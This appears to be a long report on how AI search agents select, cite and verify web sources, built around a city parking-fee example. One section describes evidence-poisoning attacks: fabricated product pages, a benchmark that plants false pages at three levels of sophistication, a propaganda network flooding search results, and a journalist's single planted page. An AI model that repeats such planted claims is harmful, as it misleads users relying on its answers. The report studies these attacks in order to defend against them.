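| GPT-5 mini | 14.3% | 44.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 24.8% | 40.5% |
| Sonar | 30.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 33.1% |
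| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% |

In one extreme case, someone asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog. The citation was faithful to the blog, matching it almost word for word, but the blog scores 1 as a source for medicine.

The opposite case came from a question about how many people with Covid-19 become seriously ill. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die and cited an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The source scored 5, but the grader gave the citation the lowest mark for fidelity because the figure does not appear on the page. The page does include estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which give a survival rate of 99.4%. Readers who can't find the figure on the cited page have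 a real reason to complain, but the model calculated it rather than inventing it. The 24.5% probably includes other citations of this kind.

The trade-off is a pattern across models, and it doesn't mean that a suitable source makes an individual citation less faithful. Seo and colleagues also graded whether each page's purpose fitted the question (an advertisement doesn't fit when someone wants a plain fact), and about 5.1% of citations failed. If the three kinds of failure were unrelated, about 0.42% of citations (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271) would have all three, which is the share the team found. An institution can therefore hope to improve both suitability and fidelity, since there is no sign in these figures that improving one must worsen the other.

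### How the measurements affect the trade-off

Part of the gap in fidelity may come from how Seo and colleagues collected the text. For Anthropic's models, they list the "cited_text" field as the text they compared with the page. This field holds the short excerpt from the page that Anthropic's tool attaches to each citation. In a sample response from Anthropic, the model's own sentence is in a separate field. If the grader received the cited text, it was often comparing a page with an excerpt from the same page, which would help explain Anthropic's low rates. The near-identical sentence from the fitness blog fits this explanation.

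For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the team took the last two sentences before each citation marker. The marker may have been meant to support only one of them, so some of these models' citations may look less faithful than they are. This makes the fidelity column an unreliable basis for ranking companies. The trade-off between fidelity and source suitability remains without Anthropic's models, since Sonar Reasoning Pro is still more faithful than GPT-5 and uses less suitable sources.

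The suitability scores don't have this problem, because they depend on the page and not on the answer. Models from the same company had similar scores, and differences between companies accounted for about 96% of the variation among the ten models' averages. Seo and colleagues think this is mainly because each company's search system determines which pages a model can choose from. Official institutions supplied 41.8% of GPT-5's citations and 11.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

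The civic test offers some support for this view. When Liu and colleagues gave every model the same search provider, the highest and lowest hit rates were only eight percentage points apart. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions and some different models, but it suggests that an institution choosing an agent should examine the search provider as carefully as the model.

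The true share of unsuitable sources could also be higher or lower than 27.1% because Seo and colleagues could not download the pages behind 36.8% of the citations. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs often blocked the download, and many of those pages would have been unsuitable. But about a quarter of the missing citations led to PDFs and office documents, which are often official or scholarly. Cities commonly publish fee schedules as PDFs, so some of the best sources for a question like the tenant's were probably left out too.

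As in Iceland, modest failure rates per citation added up across an answer. Depending on the model, 71.3% to 96.1% of responses included at least one citation that failed on suitability, fidelity or purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 gradable citations per response, and 70.6% of its responses cited at least one unsuitable source.

Again, the wording of an answer did not indicate its sources. All ten models correctly answered that ordinary fish oil contains very little vitamin A, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

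### One set of pages, four measures

The tenant's three prices show how much these measures differ on the same pages. Suppose each answer gives the price on its page.

| Measure | Basis | City's current page ($120) | City's expired schedule ($90) | Blog post ($75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic reviewers' flags | A person's judgment | Probably no flag | A flag only if the reviewer notices the date | Probably a flag |
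| Hit rate in the civic test | Owner of the website | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Suitability score | Subject and type of source | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| Fidelity score | Match between answer and page | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The hit rate and the suitability score are easy to apply to thousands of answers, and both would usually score the city higher than the blogger. Neither uses a document's date, so $90 and $120 count as equally well sourced.

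Human reviewers can notice more than automated graders, if asked. The Icelandic reviewers had no "outdated" label for web pages, yet three of their written comments complained that a page was out of date. Only they could object that a page merely repeated another, as they did when they asked for the primary source. The two automated studies graded each link separately, so if an agent cited the blog and its two copies, they would count three sources.

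## How outdated and planted pages come to be cited

The city's expired fee schedule and the blogger's old post both look like good answers to the tenant's question. Each names the permit and gives a price that was correct at the time. A page planted to mislead agents can look just as good, even if its price was never correct.

### How an old price reaches the tenant

The simplest cause is a database that nobody updates. The Icelandic service's archive holds 742 answers that 87 contributors wrote between 2011 and 2013, and it has not been updated since. Einarsson and colleagues had reviewers check 262 answers for outdated articles, and the reviewers raised only 18 flags. The rate is low for such old material, probably because the model declined to answer many questions about recent events. Such refusals don't protect against an outdated fee schedule, because an old price still answers the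 question directly and the model has no reason to decline.

Refreshing the database does not remove old documents from the web. A city may post each year's schedule as a separate file and leave the earlier ones online. An agent that falls back on web search can then find the $90 schedule on the city's own website, which also lists $120 on another page.

Copies on other sites can remain online uncorrected after the original is corrected. The city can change its own page but not the removals firm's moving guide. Similarly, a journal can mark an article as retracted on its own site while unmarked copies remain elsewhere.

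Models rarely recognize a retracted article when the retraction notice is missing. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without web access. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, and when they did identify a retraction, their reasons were often wrong. A check of 34,070 other articles found only 28 false claims of retraction. An agent therefore has to look up an article's status, because it can seldom tell from the text alone.

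### Stored copies and misleading dates

An agent can also open the right page and read an old version of it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long this can last. Between September 15 and November 10, 2026, they put pages containing secret codes on two websites of their own, asked AI services about them, changed the pages, and asked again. Their server logs showed whether a service had requested the page a second time. The main tests used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3.

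OpenAI's service began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, but about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated even after it had downloaded the new version. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three shared stored copies between customers, so another customer's question the day before could determine which version the tenant's agent reads.

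To check this on public websites, Chen and colleagues asked for numbers that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current. On 90 busy homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. A few hours' delay rarely matters for a fee that changes once a year, but it could matter a great deal for a flood warning.

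A website can send instructions on how long a copy of a page may stay in use, but the services mostly ignored them. Anthropic's service changed during the study and, from October 17, fetched a new copy of a page on the test sites if the page carried an instruction not to store it.

Errors can also persist after a website recovers. In one test, a page returned an error the first time a service requested it and worked normally afterwards. Anthropic's service did not request the page again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's requested it again after about 25 minutes, but 70% of its answers still quoted the old error. If the city's site is down for a minute when someone asks about permits, the agent may have only the blog and its copies to use for the rest of the day.

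Sometimes the agent can't read the newer document. None of the three services read text that a page loads with JavaScript, and OpenAI's rejected Word, CSV, XML and Markdown files. If the city published last year's fees as a PDF and this year's as a Word file, an agent built on OpenAI's service could find both but read only the old one.

Dates are little help here, since any small edit can renew a page's update date. Anthropic's tool reports when it retrieved a page, which shows the age of the copy but not of the fee. Many publishers put the publication date in JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable data in the page's code. When Chen and colleagues hid codes in such blocks, none of the three services could report them, probably because software strips the blocks out before the model reads the page. The model could therefore miss the correct date even when the page includes it.

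### What happens when guidance changes

The best evidence on superseded documents comes from medicine, where professional societies revise their guidelines and the earlier versions stay in the literature. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced successive versions of guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the changes. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

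They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 alone and with two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that can search the medical literature. They also changed the year in each question to ask what the earlier guideline had recommended.

| Model | Tools | Correct on the current guideline | Correct on the earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
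| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped in some combinations and hurt in others, with effects on current guidelines ranging from a loss of 3.2 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent found the right guideline in the medical literature, then ran a general web search that brought in other documents, and answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to the conflict between sources. A single case can't establish this, and both models are now old, but it illustrates the worry with web fallback, which is that further searching could lead an agent away from a correct answer it already had the source for.

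Finding the current text doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models without a search step. They gave the models an old recommendation and text from the guideline that revised it, then asked for the updated recommendation. The test covered 1,709 revisions, and GPT-5 graded the responses.

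The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%. When a new recommendation replaced an old one outright, Qwen3-4B recognized the change in 94.5% of cases and fully applied it in 41.1%.

Only a minority of these failures repeated the old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses. More often, it left out a condition, stated the advice too strongly or weakly, or applied it to the wrong group of patients. A prompt to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of responses with outdated content to 4.3%, but barely changed how often the model applied a revision in full. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically incorrect.

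A permit fee is simpler than a treatment guideline, so a model that reads both city documents and identifies the newer one will probably answer $120. It is more likely to miss a condition added with the new fee, such as a limit of one permit per household.

### Recording which version is in force

An institution can deal with much of this by storing a few facts with each document. Suppose the city's new fee took effect on July 1, 2026. The advice service's entry for the old schedule might look like this:

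| Field | Entry | What the service can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Parking fees 2024, version 2 | Distinguish it from a later file at the same address |
| Dates of effect | January 1, 2024, to June 30, 2026 | Exclude it from answers about later dates |
| Replaced by | Parking fees 2026, version 1 | Go straight to the document with the $120 fee |
| Last checked | December 1, 2026 | See how long ago anyone looked for a replacement |

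With these fields filled in, a filter like the one Wang and colleagues built can keep only the documents that satisfy

start date ≤ *t* ≤ end date

where *t* is the date the question concerns and a blank end date counts as "still in force". This date is not always today's. A tenant who asked in June 2026 about a permit starting in August needed the $120 fee, even though the city was still charging $90. For the same reason, the newest document isn't always the right one, because a city may publish its fees months before they apply.

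The difficulty is the end date, which stays blank until someone finds the replacement. The record therefore depends on scheduled re-checks.

Software can check whether a stored page has changed without downloading an unchanged page again. It sends the server the date of its copy, and the server replies with either the new version or a short "not modified" code. The developer services that Chen and colleagues tested never did this, although the test servers supported it. An advice service could run this check every night on every document in its database.

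But the check fails if the city publishes the new schedule at a new address. The 2024 file hasn't changed, so the server correctly returns "not modified" even though the fee in the file is now wrong. The service also needs to monitor the page where the city lists its schedules and have a person review each new one. For fees that usually change on January 1 or July 1, someone should check on those dates even if the software reports no change.

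*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that removes superseded facts before the answering model sees them. Retrieval takes about 2 seconds because the search doesn't use a language model, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for systems that use one to re-rank or verify results. The paper also reports that an earlier test marked old facts with labels such as "outdated", and that removing the labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 percentage points. Labeled tests therefore overstate how well such systems handle documents like expired fee schedules, which seldom carry a label. The results also suggest that an institution would gain something by labeling its own old documents.

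In the stricter test, the only clue to which fact is current is the order in which the facts entered the system. Relying on that order would be dangerous for an agent that stores what it finds on the web. If it saved the city's $120 fee on Monday and the blogger's $75 figure on Tuesday, the agent would treat the $75 as the update. A new entry should replace an old one only if it comes from the body that sets the fee and has a later effective date.

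A service can also tell the reader that something has changed. *SentryLine* (2026) is a question-answering system for cancer guidelines that the American Society of Clinical Oncology updates on a rolling schedule. It detects superseded recommendations and points out the change to the user. A tenant who remembers paying $90 would be more likely to trust the answer if it mentioned that the fee rose in July.

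### A test with planted evidence

Version records can't help with a page that was false from the start. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) cites this case as the reason for its controlled test.

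They invented 154 brands in eight product categories, including sunscreen, power banks and liver supplements. Ten agents answered 120 questions using a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages. In the poisoned versions of the collection, the team added 770 false pages at one of three levels:

- **Plain claim:** the page praises the invented brand with little support.
- **Camouflage:** the same claim appears inside an otherwise ordinary guide, ranking or review.
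- **Apparent corroboration:** the claim comes with ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback that seem to confirm it.

The brands, claims and number of false pages stayed the same, so only the presentation differed. Search results showed a title, an address and a date, and the agent had to open a page to read it. It could search and read for up to ten rounds. Bi and colleagues counted an agent as fooled if it saw an invented brand on a false page and then recommended that brand, even weakly, in its final answer. They ran every test with a standard prompt and with a cautious one, which told the agent to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to check important claims against independent sources.

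| Agent | Prompt | Plain claim | Camouflage | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Cautious | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cautious | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cautious | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Average of all ten | Standard | 43% | 48% | 51% |
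| Average of all ten | Cautious | 29% | 36% | 39% |

The cautious prompt helped on average, but its effect varied greatly between models. It cut Kimi K3's rate on plain claims by more than two-thirds and did almost nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an institution can't assume that a warning that works for one model will work for another.

Reasoning before answering also helped the two models on which Bi and colleagues tested it. With the cautious prompt, it lowered Kimi K3's overall rate from 30.1% to 21.3% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.3% to 23.5%. Both models were fooled less often when they could search repeatedly than when they received the top pages from a single search, but repeated searching did not make them much better at recognizing why the false evidence was unreliable.

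Agents searched for independent evidence about a brand and then opened a new page that wasn't planted in only about 2% of runs with the standard prompt and 17% with the cautious one. They were fooled more often as the false pages became more elaborate, but a drop in this kind of checking doesn't explain the increase, because the 17% rate was the same at all three levels. In the few runs where an agent with the cautious prompt accepted a false claim and then found independent evidence, it usually dropped the brand (17 of 23 cases), but there were too few of these cases to compare the levels.

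With the cautious prompt, agents made 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and used about 25% more text. Graders also rated the answers of all ten agents slightly less useful, by up to 0.27 points on a two-point scale.

An institution can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent will be fooled, because they cover only runs in which the agent saw a false claim. Shopping is also a hard case, since no official publisher decides which sunscreen is best. For a parking fee, the agent can check whether the page belongs to the city, and a convincing certificate doesn't make someone else's website the city's.

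### Propaganda and scarce coverage

An invented brand has no accurate coverage to compete with the false pages about it. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of competing coverage matters for planted news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot (AIN, *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 2025). In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately flooding search results and web crawlers to influence AI systems.

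In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argued instead that chatbots cite such sites mainly on topics that reliable sources barely cover, which it called data voids. It also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

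Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. According to their *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025), all four chatbots could search the web and chose when to do so. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

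The citations were concentrated in a few kinds of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The last row has no citations, which suggests that volume alone is not enough to influence chatbots. But that row contains only three prompts, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that the whole study is small. Not all the citations were harmless. Four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim, and about ten others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

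The two explanations are compatible, since someone has to plant a false page and a lack of better pages helps it reach the top of the search results. Riddle, a publication about Russia, similarly argues that the European study doesn't contradict the trend NewsGuard found. Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of prompts and what each team counted as repeating a claim. Both teams tested models from early 2025, not current chatbots.

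A 2026 test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that one web page can be enough to plant a false claim when a topic has little other coverage. Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and included a fabricated claim about Germain's own ability. Einarsson and colleagues note that AI assistants repeated the claim as fact within a day. Germain was trying to get ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries to spread lies, according to the host of a Scientific American interview with Germain, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that the topic was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it.

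Like Germain's topic, the price of a parking permit in one city gets little coverage compared with international news. Perhaps five web pages mention it. If the agent can't read the city's page, a single false or outdated page may determine the answer.

### What an allowlist stops

Limiting the agent's web access to official sites would remove some of these risks and leave others untouched.

| How the bad page reaches the agent | Does an allowlist stop it? |
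|---|---|
| The institution's database is out of date | No |
| An old document is still on the city's website | No |
| A private site has an old copy of the price | Yes |
| The agent reads a stored copy or old excerpt of an official page | No |
| An official page shows a misleading date | No |
| Someone plants a claim on their own website | Yes |
| Someone plants a claim in a user-written part of an approved site | No |
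| Someone breaks into an approved site | No |

An allowlist would have kept out Germain's page and the Pravda sites. But it could make outdated official documents more prominent by removing the private pages that mention a recent change. An institution that adopts an allowlist still needs version records, and it needs to delete anything its agent saved from other sites before the restriction began.

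User-written content is a problem for allowlists because they approve whole sites, including material the site's owner didn't write. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, which let the network's claims reach readers through a site that many people trust. Bi and colleagues also mention research in which attackers reached agents through posts on sites that accept user contributions.

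City websites have such material too. A council may post residents' letters with its meeting papers, and one of those letters could come from the blogger, complaining that a permit "costs $75". The letter would then be a PDF on the city's domain, even though nobody had attacked the site. An allowlist can reduce this risk by approving only the section of the site where the city publishes its fees.

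The type of site is also a weak guide to its content. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers read 2,183 search results, collected in January 2024 in nine languages, and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because many were on mainstream sites. About 20% of the pages on news sites supported a narrative, as did about 20% of those on government sites. The government figure comes from fewer than a hundred pages, some of which may belong to the Russian state, but it is still a reason to approve particular public bodies for particular subjects instead of government websites in general.

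A break-in at an official site is harder to guard against, because the false page has the right address and publisher. Checking pages again can help if a person reviews the changes. If the permit page listed $120 last night and lists $12 this morning, with a new payment link, someone at the advice service should phone the city before the agent uses the new version. A service that refreshes its database automatically would copy the false price and the payment link into its vetted collection.

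## Deciding which publishers count as official

An institution has to decide which publishers are official before it can limit its agent to them. No publisher is official on every subject. A city is the authority on its parking permit fee because its council sets the fee, but not on whether a drug is safe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides that.

A publisher is therefore official only for certain kinds of question. The advice service needs a list that matches each kind of question with the body responsible for the answer, not just a list of approved websites.

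When Liu and colleagues built their civic test, an expert first identified the body responsible for each combination of country, level of government and public function (such as health or social protection), and only then chose pages from its website. The order matters because someone who began by searching for good pages about parking permits might well pick the removals firm's moving guide, which is clear and on topic but wrong.

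Responsibility also differs from expertise. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) draws on the information scientist Patrick Wilson's idea of "cognitive authority", the trust people give to sources they recognize as knowledgeable about a subject. A transport economist may know more than the council about what a permit ought to cost, but only the council sets the price.

### A preferred source for each kind of fact

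The most direct method is to write the pairs down by hand. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, did this for an agent at the University of Illinois Chicago. The agent gathers evidence of what medical researchers achieved after a career grant and drafts one-sentence summaries for staff to review. Its instructions rank the sources for each kind of finding:

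| Finding | Preferred source | Weaker source |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The university's own grant record, or the funder's page for that grant | A general profile or an aggregator |
| Result from a paper | The paper's DOI, a permanent identifier | An index or a search result |
| Clinical trial | Its ClinicalTrials.gov record | None listed |
| Profile or media mention | The researcher's own page, or real news coverage | A directory that rates doctors |

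The agent queries five research databases directly: OpenAlex, PubMed, ORCID, ClinicalTrials.gov and RePORTER, the grant database of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It searches the open web for evidence those databases don't hold, such as local news and citations in policy documents.

The instructions also limit what the agent may infer from an official record. The agent takes a grant's amount and dates from RePORTER, but RePORTER's list of investigators is often empty or names only a contact person. So the agent may use RePORTER to confirm a grant, but it may not conclude from a missing name that a researcher had no part in the grant.

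Arvan and colleagues ran the agent on ten researchers on July 2, 2026, with GPT-5.1 planning and writing and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reading web pages. Two staff members then checked all 507 findings. Both kept 414 (81.7%), a few after an edit. The review took each a median of 14 minutes per researcher, while staff estimated that assembling a record by hand took 15 hours.

At least one reviewer rejected each of the other 93 findings, most often because of the source. Of these, 33 cited a weak source (such as a page from a directory of doctors), 8 cited no source, and 4 had a broken or mismatched link. Together, these 45 make up nearly half of the rejections and about 9% of all 507 findings. The list probably failed to prevent the weak citations because it ranks sources without excluding any. After the review, the team wrote a rule-based filter that would have flagged 21 findings, including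 all 8 rejected findings that cited no source. They also propose a denylist of known directories.

The reviewers kept 96.7% of the findings about career history but only about 65% of those about community and policy effects. Arvan and colleagues attribute both low figures mainly to overstated claims, though the agent also lacked a dedicated policy database and relied on the web. They didn't test the agent without its list of sources, so the list's effect is unknown. Reviewers still disagreed about sources when the agent used the list. On some grants, one reviewer corrected the source and the other rejected the whole finding.

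### Government suffixes and registers

Writing such a list takes time, so many projects start by checking how the web address ends. A site ending in .gov normally belongs to a US public body, but official sites can have other endings. German government sites use the ordinary .de ending (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2025, *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*). The Louisiana Egg Commission, run by the state's agriculture department, has a .com address.

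Loose matching can also accept fake official sites. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a collection of text for training language models, reports that some spam sites pose as .gov sites. Software that only looks for ".gov" somewhere in the address could accept them. Two members of the MixtureVitae team checked every government domain on their list by hand.

A government register is a better starting point. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), an audit of election information in the US, used the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of nearly 10,000 .gov domains and the General Services Administration's list of 9,200 government websites outside .gov and .mil. Both registers record the level of government, the agency that maintains each site and some information about the area it serves, which helps match a publisher to a question. The researchers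 still had to add some city and county sites by hand because those sites used .us domains, which are also open to private owners.

Some public bodies have no official site to list. *Towards an automated repository for indexing, analysis and characterization* (2020) reports that a large but unknown number of Mexico's roughly 2,457 municipalities had no official site. An agent limited to official websites would have no local source to read when answering a question about one of them.

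### Scores for whole websites

A scoring system can cover sites that no one has listed. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. They gave 133 domains a score out of 100. An unlisted site gets 70 if it ends in .gov, .edu or .org, and 35 if it has any other ending and a secure connection. The software opens only pages from sites that score at least 60, and tries at most three per subject, starting with the highest score.

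The rule makes errors in both directions when applied to the tenant's question:

| Site | Score | Eligible to be read? | Official for the permit fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 92 | Yes | No |
| ResearchGate, where researchers share papers | 75 | Yes | No |
| WebMD, a commercial health site | 72 | Yes | No |
| Neighbourhood directory ending in .org | 70 | Yes | No |
| City website ending in .gov | 70 | Yes | Yes |
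| City website ending in .us or .com | 35 | No | Yes |

Anyone can register a .org address, so the directory with the old $75 price scores the same as the city's .gov site and twice as much as a city's .us site. The scores don't depend on the question, so if the search also returned two newspapers and an encyclopedia, those three would come first and even the .gov site could go unread.

Saeed and Razniewski designed the scores for encyclopedia subjects, for which a newspaper or *Britannica* is often a sensible source. They don't report how often the scores misjudge a site, but they found no usable web evidence for 122 (28.2%) of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article. They warn that this may skew their results towards well-documented subjects, which don't include something like one city's parking permit.

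Scores can also come from links rather than a person's judgment. Yao and colleagues used PageRank, which rates a site highly if other highly rated sites link to it. They tested whether this kind of authority helps an agent answer 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as medicine. Each question came with ten web pages, chosen to mix high and low PageRank. A model rated the pages' authority from their addresses alone and passed along the highest-rated ones.

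Filtering by authority helped all five small models tested. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly without a filter and 76.7% when it kept only the page it considered most authoritative. When it kept only the most relevant page, accuracy fell to 51.7%. This suggests that on contested health questions, a rough idea of who published a page can be more useful for choosing sources than how closely the page matches the question.

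This approach works less well for a city. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some highly authoritative official sites have a low PageRank because few pages link to them. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) reports a wide range in a similar score, domain authority, among government sources that ChatGPT cited. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored 94, healthdirect Australia 69, and a county health board in Ohio 39. A cut-off of 60 would exclude the county board even on questions about its own services.

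### Asking a model to sort the sites

A language model can label sites that appear on no list. Tonneau and colleagues sorted the sites in their propaganda study into nine categories, including news, blogs and government. They took most of the labels from existing lists and used GPT-5 nano for the rest. One person checked a sample of 90 domains and found 71 (79%) in the right category. Labels from the lists were right about 89% of the time, and labels from the model 72%.

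The government label was correct for 92% of the sites checked, compared with 50% for the blog label and 42% for the research institute label. With only about 12 sites per category, 92% probably means one mistake. Overall accuracy rose to 92% when the team weighted each site by its number of pages, because most mistakes involved rarely seen sites. The weighted figure is of little use to a tenants' service, whose best source is often a rarely seen site. The check also started from the labels that sites had received, so it provides little evidence of how many government sites were given another label.

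Software can classify familiar sites about as well as people can. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in answers about mental health, compared an automatic classifier with two people on 200 domains. The classifier's agreement with the two people was 0.86 and 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other at 0.88. But even a perfectly accurate "government" label wouldn't distinguish the tenant's city from a neighboring city or the Food and Drug Administration.

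A model may guess what a little-known site is from its name. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that wrongly assumed a site with "migrationcenter" in its address dealt with immigration and visa services. A model could similarly mistake a private site with "cityparking" in its address for an official one.

Yao and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked models which of two domains had more authority. Using their best method, four of the five models chose correctly at least about 98% of the time when the domains were far apart on PageRank, but no model exceeded 52% on close pairs from the names alone. Adding page text raised the best result on close pairs to 84%.

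Models also have trouble picking out unreliable pages from search results. *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can select every less credible page. It scores them by exact match, which requires the whole selection to be right, and by F1, which gives partial credit.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 40.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.0% | 83.9% |
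| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 66.0% |

Describing three kinds of suspect site in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's exact matches from 5% to 38% but left GPT-4o at 10%. The three kinds were promotional company sites, sites where anyone can upload content, and unofficial or unverified sites. Lin and colleagues found that models often accepted a page because it looked informative, even when its origin was doubtful.

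The gaps between scores suggest that the test had only about 20 questions, so small differences between models mean little. Newer versions of these models may also do better. Even so, an institution would be wise to let a model suggest publishers and have a person confirm them, especially since the person has to check each publisher only once, however many questions the agent then answers from it.

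### Why a domain is too coarse a unit

These methods usually approve or reject a whole domain, but one domain can host several publishers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes how GOV.UK replaced the separate websites of British government departments. A service that approves GOV.UK approves every department on every subject. To match publishers with questions, it also has to list the department.

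A government domain can also host other people's work. PubMed is on the NIH's domain, but its abstracts come from researchers around the world, and the NIH doesn't vouch for their conclusions. Saeed and Razniewski accounted for this by scoring PubMed as an academic source, separately from the NIH.

Even when the city writes everything on its site, the documents don't all carry the same authority. An adopted fee schedule sets the price, while a press release might announce a proposed price of $135 that the council later rejects. The city publishes both on the same domain as the expired 2024 schedule.

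The opposite problem arises when an official body publishes on a site it doesn't own. Some Mexican municipalities have official Facebook profiles, and a city may post its ordinances on a legal publisher's website. A rule that covers the whole domain would either exclude the city or admit everyone else who publishes there. Blocking a whole domain can also conflict with the score given to one of its sites. LLMpedia's list gives Google Scholar a score of 80, but the software never reads it because another rule blocks everything on Google's domain.

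The alternative is to judge each document. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the sources cited by the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, did this with a series of questions. The first is whether the work is peer-reviewed research, the second is whether it is an official publication of a government body, and later ones cover news, opinion and company material. If a reference entry is about a specific book or article, the coder classifies that work instead of the entry. By this test, a resident's letter in a city council's meeting papers counts as opinion, even though it is on the city's website.

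In the propaganda study, the list of suspect domains flagged 35% of the pages that supported a propaganda narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support one. GPT-5.4, which read the English text of each page, flagged 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 27% of its flags were wrong. Judging propaganda is a different task from recognizing a fee schedule, but this rough comparison suggests that reading the page helps a great deal and still leaves many errors.

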